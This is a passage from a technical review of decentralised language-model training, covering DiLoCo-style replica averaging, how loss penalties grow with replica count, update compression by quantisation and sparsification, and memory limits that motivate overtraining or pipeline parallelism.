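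*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval between exchanges during training. After each exchange, it checks how far the replicas have moved and how well their changes agree, and lengthens the interval if the drift looks safe. It also adjusts the momentum and the outer learning rate, because a longer interval puts more learning into each outer update. In a test with four replicas, the full method gave a lower loss than DiLoCo, but flexible intervals without these adjustments gave a slightly higher one.

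With eight replicas and a model of 215 million parameters, AutoLoCo needed 73 exchanges to DiLoCo's 100. AutoLoCo's loss was 2.784, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo and 2.723 for data parallelism. The traffic saving and quality gain were both modest, and most of the gap in loss between DiLoCo and data parallelism remained.

Momentum can become unstable at long intervals. *Outer-Momentum Restarting in High-Dimensional Two-Phase Optimization* (2026) examines a simple remedy, clearing the momentum record every few rounds. Its experiments used a model of 150 million parameters, two replicas and intervals of 64 to 2,048 steps. According to Sharma and colleagues, these restarts widen the range of settings at which training stays stable.

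Two other groups changed how replicas exchange results. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues ran the whole exchange in the background of the next round, so replicas began that round before they had fully synchronised. At H = 100 on links of 200 megabits per second, simulated utilisation rose from 53 to 100 per cent, while perplexity after 10 billion tokens rose from 18.65 to 19.42. They estimated that training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks instead of 29. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), replicas of a 551-million-parameter model exchanged results with randomly chosen peers every 30 steps. With two peers each, they matched DiLoCo's loss without an exchange among all replicas at once.

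### Conditions the experiments leave out

All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. The largest model that Charles and colleagues trained from scratch had 10 billion parameters and used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/40,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. They trained it at H = 30, so the evidence on longer intervals comes from even smaller models. None of the models was a mixture of experts like DeepSeek's V3. Each expert in such a model learns from fewer tokens, so its changes might be noisier and harder to average.

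Small runs also allow far more tuning. Horoi and colleagues searched over momentum and two learning rates at their smallest scale, which a developer could not afford to do with a frontier model. However, Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate barely changed with model size, and that settings predicted from small models worked at 4 and 10 billion parameters.

Most of the experiments used simulators to estimate the effect of slow links, and assumed that all replicas run at the same speed and finish every round. He and colleagues did test 16 workers on separate machines, with measured throughput of 1.3 to 1.5 gigabits per second each. But that run lasted about seven hours and only fine-tuned an existing model of 8 billion parameters, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

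Loss may also understate the damage to particular skills. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with eight replicas, the loss was 0.911 with DiLoCo and 0.875 with data parallelism. On a programming test, the DiLoCo model scored 15.2 per cent and the data-parallel model scored 25.6 per cent. AutoLoCo's loss was within 0.002 of data parallelism's, and its model scored 22.6 per cent.

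## Experiments on how the loss grows with the number of sites

Adding replicas makes the merged model worse, even when the interval between exchanges stays the same. This matters for a developer with many small sites, because each site that trains its own copy of the model adds a replica. Researchers usually measure the effect by dividing a fixed amount of text and a fixed total batch among more and more replicas.

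### Why more replicas make less progress

All replicas start a round with the same parameters, but each trains on different text. A gradient calculated from a sample of text points partly in the direction that would lower the loss on all text and partly in a direction specific to that sample, so after one step the replicas have slightly different parameters. Each replica then calculates its next gradient at its own parameters, and the differences build on one another. This is called replica drift. Averaging the replicas at the end of the round cancels much of the sampling noise, but it doesn't correct the error from calculating gradients at parameters that had drifted.

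Averaging also has diminishing returns. If every replica moves the same distance in the useful direction, so does their average, and extra replicas only reduce the noise. Doubling from one replica to two halves the variance of the noise, but doubling from eight to sixteen, which also doubles the FLOP, removes only a sixteenth of a single replica's variance.

The developer can avoid the extra FLOP by giving each replica a smaller batch, but this makes each replica's gradients noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified case where the inner and outer optimisers are both plain SGD. In that case, adding replicas always helps if the batch size per replica stays fixed, but splitting a fixed total batch among several replicas generates more noise than using one replica at the same learning rates.

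AdamW adds a further problem because each replica divides every gradient value by a running estimate of that value's typical size before the replicas are averaged. Suppose two replicas calculate gradients of +3 and −1 for the same parameter. Ordinary data parallelism averages them to +1 and then moves the parameter. But on its first step AdamW responds only to a gradient's sign, so the two replicas would move the parameter by equal amounts in opposite directions, and their average would not change.

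To separate this effect from drift, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues had replicas of a 178-million-parameter model exchange results after every step, which leaves no time for drift to build up (*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, 2026).

| Replicas | Loss, exchange every step | Loss, exchange every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.880 | 2.880 |
| 8 | 2.932 | 2.952 |
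| 64 | 3.157 | 3.208 |

With 64 replicas, exchanging at every step instead of every 30 steps recovered only about a sixth of the lost quality, so drift is probably the smaller part of the loss at the 30-step interval. The comparison is inexact because the 30-step runs used outer momentum and the one-step runs used plain averaging.

Most of the remaining error was random. In the noisiest directions, the systematic error that AdamW introduced was about a fifth the size of the random error. But AdamW concentrated the random error in directions where the loss curved steeply, so small errors raised the loss far more than they would in a typical direction. With 64 replicas, the curvature in the noisiest direction was 460 to 730 times that in a typical direction, compared with 86 to 170 times with eight replicas.

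### From 35 million to 10 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments on the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, each on about 20 tokens of web text per parameter, with one, two, four and eight replicas and an exchange every 30 steps. For each model size and number of replicas, they searched for the best batch size, learning rate and outer learning rate, and widened the search range whenever the best value was at its edge. The replicas divided each batch among themselves, so all runs of one model size used the same FLOP. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four replicas, using settings extrapolated from the smaller models.

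The table shows how the loss differed from that of ordinary data parallelism. A positive percentage means a worse model. The last column gives the result for eight replicas as a compute penalty.

| Parameters | Loss, data parallelism | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Penalty, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 90 million | 3.167 | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9 |
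| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.26 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.18% | +0.27% | not run | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.19% | +0.29% | not run | |

The conversion takes four steps, shown here for the smallest model:

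1. In ordinary training, the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters.
2. Eight replicas of the 35-million-parameter model had a loss 3.9 per cent higher. Ordinary training would give that loss to a model smaller by a factor of 1.039^(1/0.0953), or about 1.49. That is a model of roughly 23 million parameters.
3. The amount of text grew in proportion to the model, so compute grew with N².
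4. The compute penalty is 1.49², or about 2.2.

For the model with 2.4 billion parameters, 1.011^(1/0.0953) is about 1.12, and its square is 1.26. Because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, small measurement errors in the loss cause noticeable errors in the penalty.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. A single replica with the outer optimiser did better than ordinary training at every model size, by 0.4 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters. The penalty for eight replicas is about 1.36 measured against that run, compared with 1.26 against ordinary training.

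Charles and colleagues' batch-size results favour dispersed training more than the table does. The table compares each method at its own best batch size, but a developer who wanted to finish sooner would use larger batches and fewer steps. Ordinary data parallelism lost quality quickly as batches grew, and fell behind training with two, four and eventually eight replicas. However, a single replica with the outer optimiser also tolerated large batches well.

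When Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text, with up to four replicas, the loss curves of the different methods stayed roughly parallel, so the gaps between them changed little.

### Whether the penalty vanishes in larger models

The penalty for eight replicas fell at every increase in model size. To see where this trend leads, Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the results for each number of replicas:

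- Ordinary data parallelism: loss = 18.129 × N^−0.0953
- Four replicas: loss = 19.762 × N^−0.0992
- Eight replicas: loss = 21.051 × N^−0.1018

The curves for more replicas start higher and fall faster, so they eventually cross the curve for ordinary training. Setting the equations equal puts the crossing at about 4 billion parameters for four replicas and about 10 billion for eight. If the curves held for a frontier model with hundreds of billions of parameters, training it as eight replicas would lose nothing.

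The runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters support this only for two replicas. With two replicas, the fitted curves predicted a loss about 0.2 per cent below that of ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, and the measured loss was 0.19 per cent below. With four, they predicted the same loss as ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and a loss about 0.35 per cent lower at 10 billion. The measured losses were 0.27 and 0.29 per cent higher, a penalty of about 1.06. (The paper prints 0.18 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27.) The gap for four replicas had shrunk steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters and then stopped shrinking.

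These gaps are too small to settle the question. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas and ordinary training differed by 0.006 in loss. The single-replica run at that size reached a loss of 2.103 with one way of extrapolating the settings and 2.086 with another, a difference almost three times as large. Imperfect settings could have hidden a real advantage for four replicas, or made their disadvantage look smaller by weakening the baseline.

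The conversion to compute is also less certain at this size. The fitted curve for ordinary training gives a loss of 2.02 at 10 billion parameters, but the actual run reached 2.090. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, the loss fell roughly as model size to the power −0.07. With that flatter slope, the four-replica penalty at 10 billion parameters is about 1.09 instead of 1.06.

Google has since trained larger models with eight replicas. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares eight replicas with ordinary data parallelism at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and on two mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. The two methods scored similarly on standard tests of language and image understanding at every size. The replicas exchanged a fragment of the model at each step, so the whole model synchronised every 24 steps. The merging rule averaged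 the size and the direction of the replicas' changes separately.

Test scores are less sensitive than loss, though. In that study, ordinary training of the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7 to 70.1 on the language tests, depending on the number of simulated hardware failures, and the eight-replica runs averaged 69.8 to 70.1. A difference in loss of around 1 per cent could easily go undetected amid variation of that size, so the result rules out a large penalty at 9 billion parameters but not one of 1.2 or 1.3 per cent.

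### Extrapolating to thousands of replicas

If thousands of small sites each trained a replica, there would be far more replicas than Charles and colleagues tested. Two extrapolations from their data give an idea of the penalty.

Epoch AI says that its penalty of 1.5 at eight replicas "naively" suggests a penalty of about 6 at 10,000. This follows if every doubling of the replicas multiplies the penalty by the same amount. Eight replicas are three doublings, so each doubling multiplies the penalty by about 1.14, and the 13.3 doublings to 10,000 replicas give about 6.

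The other extrapolation uses a single formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs at once, with M for the number of replicas:

loss = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To cancel the last factor, the model must grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.118. Compute grows with the square of that, or about M^0.24, so the penalty is a factor of about 1.65 at eight replicas and 9 at 10,000.

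Both methods assume that the penalty depends only on the number of replicas, although the table shows it falling with model size. A penalty of 1.5 fits the models of about 335 million parameters, while the 2.4-billion-parameter results give 1.26. Both methods also extrapolate more than a thousand times beyond the data. Of the more flexible formulas that Charles and colleagues tried, the one that best predicted the held-out losses at 2.4 billion parameters made the exponent of N change in proportion to M. At thousands of replicas, that formula predicts that larger models do worse than small ones, so it isn't useful for extrapolation.

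In 2026, Horoi and colleagues trained models of 178 and 512 million parameters using both DiLoCo and their own method, IsoLoCo, with up to 128 replicas and an exchange every 30 steps. The next table converts the resulting losses into compute penalties in the same way as before and compares them directly with the two extrapolations.

| Replicas | Constant factor per doubling | Single formula | DiLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
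|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 24 | not run | 7.0 | not run |

With eight replicas, the two research groups got similar results despite using different training text. DiLoCo's loss was 2.4 per cent above that of ordinary training at 178 million parameters, and Charles and colleagues measured 2.3 per cent at 180 million. With 128 replicas, the loss was 16.5 per cent above that of ordinary training for DiLoCo and 9.7 per cent above it for IsoLoCo. Both extrapolations are far too low for DiLoCo at this scale. Ordinary training could have reached DiLoCo's loss with a model of about 36 million parameters.

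The extrapolations fail because each doubling of the replicas raised the loss by more than the one before. For DiLoCo at 178 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.013 from one replica to two, by 0.055 from 8 to 16, and by 0.160 from 64 to 128. Under the single formula, every doubling would add only about 0.8 per cent, or roughly 0.024. *LACCO* (2026) reports the same acceleration in a model of 134 million parameters, where DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.941 with two replicas to 2.961 with four, 3.029 with eight and 3.143 with sixteen. Those runs kept the other settings constant as the replicas increased, which may exaggerate the effect.

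Very small batches probably explain part of the penalty. The 178-million-parameter runs had a total batch of 524,000 tokens, so each of 128 replicas received about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages. If 128 replicas shared DeepSeek's 60-million-token batch, each would receive about 470,000 tokens, and the penalty could be far smaller than 24. With 10,000 replicas, however, each would receive only 6,000 tokens, about as few as in the worst of these experiments.

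Batch size per replica does not fully explain the loss either. The 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas and the 178-million-parameter model with 16 both gave each replica about 33,000 tokens. Compared with ordinary training, the loss was 8.7 per cent worse with 64 replicas and 4.3 per cent worse with 16. For plain DiLoCo, then, penalties of 6 or 9 at 10,000 replicas look optimistic. Much larger models might do better, but nobody has published a test with even 128 replicas on a model of a billion parameters or more.

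### Reducing the damage at high replica counts

Much of the loss comes from how each replica transforms its gradients, so Belilovsky and colleagues replaced AdamW inside the replicas with other optimisers. SOAP and SPlus worked best. They track how the gradient values in each layer vary together and use this to spread the noise more evenly across directions. The replicas still exchanged results every 30 steps. The table gives the losses for a 512-million-parameter model.

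| Optimiser in each replica | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 |

With SPlus, the loss at 96 replicas was about 2 per cent above that of ordinary data parallelism with the same optimiser, a penalty of roughly 1.5. The same comparison with AdamW gives a penalty of about 10. But a developer with one site would choose the best optimiser for one site, which here is SOAP. The loss with SPlus at 96 replicas was 3.9 per cent higher than with SOAP at a single site, a penalty of about 2.2. Better optimisers have therefore brought the measured penalty down to slightly below the 2.4 and 3.0 that the two extrapolations give, at least for 96 replicas.

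SOAP and SPlus need extra memory to store records of each layer. A remedy that avoids this is to lengthen AdamW's averaging window as the batch per replica shrinks, so that its estimate of each gradient's typical size still draws on the same number of tokens. With 64 replicas of the 512-million-parameter model, this change alone lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849 and IsoLoCo's from 2.734 to 2.702. Horoi and colleagues kept the window fixed, so the penalties they measured at high replica counts are probably somewhat too high.

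Replicas can also exchange a small part of the model at every step to keep their parameters close together. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each replica sent about 3 per cent of its parameters to half of the other replicas after each step. On a model of 134 million parameters, the loss was 3.19 with eight replicas and 3.23 with 128, compared with 3.17 for ordinary data parallelism. The penalty at 128 replicas is about 1.5, the lowest of any of these experiments at that number.

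That result would not help a developer with slow links. With 128 replicas, each one sends 3 per cent of the model to 64 others, or about two full copies of the model per step, which is as much as ordinary data parallelism sends. The method sends less only when there are few replicas. With eight, each sends about an eighth of a copy per step.

Cagnasso and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about a billion of them active for each token. Eight replicas sent a quarter of a copy per step and reached a loss of 2.368, compared with 2.362 for ordinary training. This corresponds to a penalty of about 1.05, though the conversion is based on models that use every parameter for every token.

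## Experiments on sending smaller updates

In most of the experiments on intervals and replica counts, each synchronising replica sent an update with one value for every parameter in the model. A developer with slow links can also make these updates smaller. Quantisation records each value with fewer bits, and sparsification leaves most of the values out. Both discard information, so each update may improve the model less.

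### Fewer bits per value

A 4-bit value can take only 16 levels, and a 2-bit value only four. The replica rounds each value to one of these levels and sends the level's number, along with a short table giving the value each level represents. Linear quantisation spaces the levels evenly across the range. Statistical quantisation sets them according to the distribution of the values, usually with more levels where values are common.

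In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested linear and statistical quantisation on DiLoCo and on MuLoCo, a variant that uses the Muon optimiser inside each replica. Muon rescales each layer's update so that it is about equally strong in every direction. The test model had 416 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens, with eight replicas that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Neither DiLoCo nor MuLoCo lost any quality down to 4 bits. At 2 bits, linear quantisation severely reduced quality, while statistical quantisation reduced it only a little.

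The result depends partly on how the replicas add up their values. If sites pass a running total around a ring, each one unpacks the total, adds its own values and compresses it again, so rounding errors build up with every site. Thérien and colleagues modelled a different exchange, in which each replica adds up everyone's values for one part of the model and then sends out the total. This takes two rounds of compression, however many replicas there are.

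Updates seem to need at least about two bits per value. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 512 million parameters, which reached a loss of 2.70 with either 2-bit or 32-bit values. With 1-bit values the loss was 4.79, so training had largely failed.

MuLoCo also loses less performance than DiLoCo with many replicas. Thérien and colleagues found that Muon's steps point in more similar directions than AdamW's, so less of the progress cancels out in the average. In runs without compression at 15 billion parameters, MuLoCo with 16 replicas performed nearly as well as with one, and matched ordinary AdamW training on standard tests.

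### Only the largest values

In top-k sparsification, a replica sends only the k largest values from each block of the update. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 per cent of the values, the loss was lower with the largest values (2.70) than with a random selection (2.98).

The replica also has to send the position of each value, which can take more space than the value itself. In a block of 4,096 values, a position takes 12 bits. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent 64 values from each block at 2 bits each, so a block took 64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as much. Many runs use 16-bit values, and sending all of those would take 73 times as much.

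Estimates of the savings from sending only some values are too optimistic if they leave out the data needed to mark which values were sent. Epoch AI suggests that going from 8 bits to 4 per value and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger on the same links. The simplest marking method adds one bit per parameter, which reduces the saving from eightfold to fourfold.

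Sparse updates are also harder to add together, because replicas choose different entries and the sum is much less sparse than any one message. Each replica therefore usually sends its message to all the others, so the data each one receives grows with the number of replicas. Lidin and colleagues' messages contain about 0.22 bits per parameter. With plain 2-bit quantisation, each replica receives about 4 bits per parameter (2 while adding up the updates and 2 for the total), whatever the number of replicas. With more than about 19 replicas, each one therefore receives more data under the sparse method than under plain quantisation.

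### Error feedback

Without a correction, top-k would never send small but persistent changes. Error feedback fixes this by having each replica store whatever it did not send and add it to the next round's changes. Suppose a model has three parameters, and a replica calculates the same changes every round (0.9, 0.4 and −0.1) but can send only one value each time.

| Round | Stored values plus new changes | Sent | Left in the store |
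|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.9 for parameter 1 | 0, 0.4, −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.8, −0.2 | 0.9 for parameter 1 | 0, 0.8, −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.2, −0.3 | 1.2 for parameter 2 | 0.9, 0, −0.3 |

The store lets parameter 2 get its full change, two rounds late. Without it, the replica would send 0.9 for parameter 1 every round and parameter 2 would never move. Sarfi and colleagues multiply the stored values by 0.95 each round so that leftovers fade. A store can correct rounding errors from quantisation in the same way.

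### Compression at every step

Early successes came from fine-tuning. *CocktailSGD* (2023) combined random and top-k sparsification with quantisation, and cut traffic up to 117-fold while fine-tuning models of up to 20 billion parameters, without hurting convergence. On links of 500 megabits per second, training took about 1.2 times as long as on a data-centre network. Fine-tuning is probably an easier test than training from scratch, because it starts from a model that already works.

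In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch. Their replicas exchange data at every step, but each keeps its own momentum, built from its gradients, and sends only a compressed extract of it. A replica divides the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 values, applies the discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG images), and sends the k largest transformed values from each block. It then subtracts some or all of what it sent from its momentum. The momentum therefore also serves as the error-feedback store, so error feedback takes no extra memory.

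The table gives results for a model of about 1.2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| Method | Data sent per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, uncompressed | 2,417 MB | 43% | 51% | 68% |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 47% | 53% | 70% |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 6.9 MB | 44% | 51% | 69% |
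| DeMo, k = 1 | 3.4 MB | 41% | 52% | 69% |

DeMo matched AdamW while sending 350 times less data, and only its HellaSwag score fell below AdamW's when k was 1. But the comparison favored DeMo. The models trained on about 85 tokens per parameter, four times the usual amount, which may have hidden some of the loss in quality. Peng and colleagues also took AdamW's learning rates for these runs from earlier work instead of tuning them.

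Sarfi and colleagues got a much worse result for DeMo when training on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Their 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.83 with DeMo and 2.69 with AdamW. This gap corresponds to a compute penalty of about 2.9 on the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training. Sarfi and colleagues were comparing DeMo with their own method, so they had less reason to get the best results from DeMo.

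### Sparse updates inside DiLoCo

Sarfi and colleagues' method, SparseLoCo, combines sparse updates with DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronizations. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo worked badly, even with error feedback. The researchers suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large values from each round until those values dominate later updates.

SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum. The error-feedback store does a similar job, since it also accumulates changes from past rounds. To check this, Sarfi and colleagues trained DiLoCo without sparsifying its messages. The loss was 2.760 with outer momentum, 2.868 without it, and 2.761 when each replica kept its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest quarter of the entries, much as error feedback does.

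Thérien and colleagues kept DiLoCo's outer momentum, which may explain why they found that quality fell quickly under top-k, even with error feedback. They considered 2-bit quantisation more attractive than sending 5 to 10 per cent of the values.

The next table shows Sarfi and colleagues' main experiment, which trained a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens using eight replicas. In the DiLoCo and SparseLoCo runs, the replicas exchanged updates every 15 steps.

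| Method | Data per exchange | Exchanges | Loss | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallelism | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 | 1.0 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit values | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 | 1.7 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.70 | 1.1 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 | 2.2 |

When it sent 3.12 per cent of the values, SparseLoCo cut total traffic almost 900-fold and did better than DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much per exchange. Its loss on a small mixture-of-experts model (645 million parameters, 273 million active) was 2.741, compared with 2.739 for AdamW and 2.803 for DiLoCo.

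### Whether the losses add up

*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) estimates that any single compression method can shrink updates about 64-fold before quality suffers. Developers on slower links therefore have to combine heavy compression with long intervals between synchronizations, and the two interact badly. The table gives SparseLoCo's loss for the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas, compared with 2.69 for AdamW.

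| Share of values sent | Every 15 steps | Every 50 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |

Sending 1.56 per cent of the values every 15 steps gave a slightly better model than DiLoCo at the same interval. Lengthening DiLoCo's interval from 15 steps to 100 raised the loss by 0.11. If the two effects added up, making both changes would give a loss of about 2.85, but the measured loss was 3.02. The compute penalty is therefore about 11 instead of 3.4.

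This is probably because a longer round draws on more text and significantly changes more of the parameters, so a small selection misses more of what the replica learned. The best share of values to send rose from about 3 per cent with rounds of 15 steps to 25 per cent with rounds of 100. In a separate test with rounds of 250 steps and twice as much text, it was 50 per cent. Results were worse with more replicas. With 32 replicas, rounds of 100 steps and 1.56 per cent of the values sent, the loss was 3.21.

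The penalty seems to be smaller for larger models. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion parameters on 16 replicas that sent 6.25 per cent of the values every 50 steps. Its loss was 2.36, against 2.34 for AdamW, a penalty of about 1.2. The same settings gave a penalty of about 2.7 at 512 million parameters. Because the losses are given to only two decimal places, the penalty for the larger model could be from 1.1 to 1.3.

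### A ladder of savings

Home connections would need 5,000 years to exchange updates for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, and combining these methods shortens that time. The table includes only transfer time for the full run, on the same home and business lines as the earlier calculations. The last column gives the penalty Sarfi and colleagues measured on a small model with eight replicas.

| Method | Home line | Business line | Penalty at 512 million parameters |
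|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange every step, 32 bits | over 5,000 years | 32 years | 1.0 |
| Exchange every 100 steps | about 50 years | 117 days | 3.9 |
| Also send only 25% of values, at 2 bits | 2.5 years | 5.5 days | 2.7 |
| Or send 1.56% of values, at 2 bits (146-fold compression) | about 4 months | 19 hours | 11 |

The third row allows one extra bit per parameter to mark the positions. (SparseLoCo's different handling of momentum is why its penalty is lower than that of the row above.)

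The transfer times assume that each site sends one compressed message and receives one combined result of the same size, which is optimistic for sparse updates. If eight sites on home lines exchanged the smallest messages directly, each would receive seven per round, and the total transfer time would be about 15 months instead of four. The table also assumes that the number of updates stays the same, but a developer who made up for a weaker model by training on more text would need more updates.

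On the home line, even the best case adds four months of transfers to a run that might take 100 days to compute. Sites could compute during some of that transfer time, but Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that overlapping a whole round also lowers model quality.

On the business line, bandwidth is no longer the main limit. Transfers would take under a week in either of the last two rows, whereas uncompressed exchanges every 100 steps would take longer than the computing. The loss in learning remains, and it is by far the largest in the setting that saves the most traffic. A frontier model might lose much less than a model of 512 million parameters, but Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model trained with the 146-fold compression, exchanged results every 30 steps. At that interval, transfers over the home line would take more than a year.

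## Experiments on dividing one model among several sites

Compression like Covenant-72B's shrinks the updates that replicas send, but it does not reduce the memory each replica occupies. Data parallelism requires every site to hold the complete model and its optimiser state. A site with too little memory cannot train a replica, however fast its connection.

### How much memory a replica needs

During training with AdamW, the chips store at least four values for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and running averages of its past gradients and of their squares. At 4 bytes each, the four values take 16 bytes.

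| | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.28 TB | 4 TB |
| Gradients | 0.28 TB | 4 TB |
| AdamW's running averages | 0.56 TB | 8 TB |
| Total | 1.12 TB | 16 TB |
| H100s needed to hold the total | 14 | 200 |

Activations take additional memory. DiLoCo's two extra copies of the model would raise the totals to about 1.7 and 24 terabytes, although Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of that increase. Storing every value in 2 bytes would halve the figures but might reduce accuracy. Each replica needs its own memory, so ten sites training a trillion-parameter model by data parallelism would need at least 160 terabytes in total, even if the developer were willing to train slowly.

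Chips can use ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower than their own. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four layers as wide as GPT-3's. A batch took 273 minutes, compared with 168 minutes when the layers were divided among the same 16 machines. On layers a third as wide, using ordinary memory was faster, at 34 minutes compared with 44.

If the desired model still does not fit at any single site, a developer can train a smaller one on more text or divide the larger one among the sites.

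### A smaller model trained on more text

In the Chinchilla study of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. They refitted the formula to 240 data points reconstructed from a published chart:

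loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The constant is the loss that no model can get below, the middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from having too little text. For a fixed amount of compute, the total loss is lowest when the last two terms are nearly equal. At 70 billion parameters, that means about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter.

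Suppose a site can hold only 70 billion parameters, and the developer trains the model on ten times the optimal amount of text:

1. At the optimum, the size term is 0.0815 and the text term is 0.0775.
2. Ten times more text lowers the text term to 0.0334 and leaves the size term unchanged, so the loss is 1.932.
3. A balanced model would reach the same loss with 178 billion parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens.
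4. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the overtrained model uses about 1.6 times as much as the balanced one.

| Text for a 70-billion-parameter model | Loss | Balanced model with the same loss | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 trillion tokens | 1.976 | 70 billion parameters | 1.0 |
| 13 trillion (10-fold overtraining) | 1.932 | 178 billion parameters | 1.6 |
| 39 trillion (30-fold overtraining) | 1.921 | 238 billion parameters | 2.7 |

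Overtraining saves only a limited amount of memory. With 10-fold overtraining, a model can match a balanced one 2.5 times its size, and with 30-fold, one 3.4 times its size. Even with unlimited text, the ratio could not exceed about 6.8, because adding text does not shrink the size term. A replica matching a balanced trillion-parameter model would need 6.3 terabytes at 10-fold overtraining or 4.7 terabytes at 30-fold, instead of 16. Text would also run short. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, contains 15 trillion tokens, less than half of what the last row of the table requires.

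These penalties are extrapolations, since the Chinchilla models had up to about 16 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The study's original constants would give lower penalties, about 1.4 and 2.1, but they put the optimum at around 70 tokens per parameter, while the study's other two methods both gave about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the study's guidance on balancing model size and training text.

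Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Besiroglu and colleagues note that other researchers have used the formula to plan spending on training and use together. A developer who would have chosen 10-fold overtraining at a single site would lose only a factor of about 1.7 by going to 30-fold.

### Passing activations between sites

Pipeline parallelism reduces the memory each site needs much further. If eight sites each hold an eighth of the layers, each needs about an eighth of the memory. The group of layers that one site or machine holds is called a stage.

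For every token, a stage in the middle of the chain sends one set of activations forward and one set of gradients back. DeepSeek's V3 represents each token with about 7,000 values, so at 32 bits per value the two sets total about 450,000 bits. For 14 trillion tokens, sending them would take about 3,300 years on the 60-megabit home line and 20 years on the 10-gigabit business line. Exchanging V3's full gradients at every step would take 5,000 years on the home line and 32 years on the business line, so neither method is practical without further cuts in the data sent.

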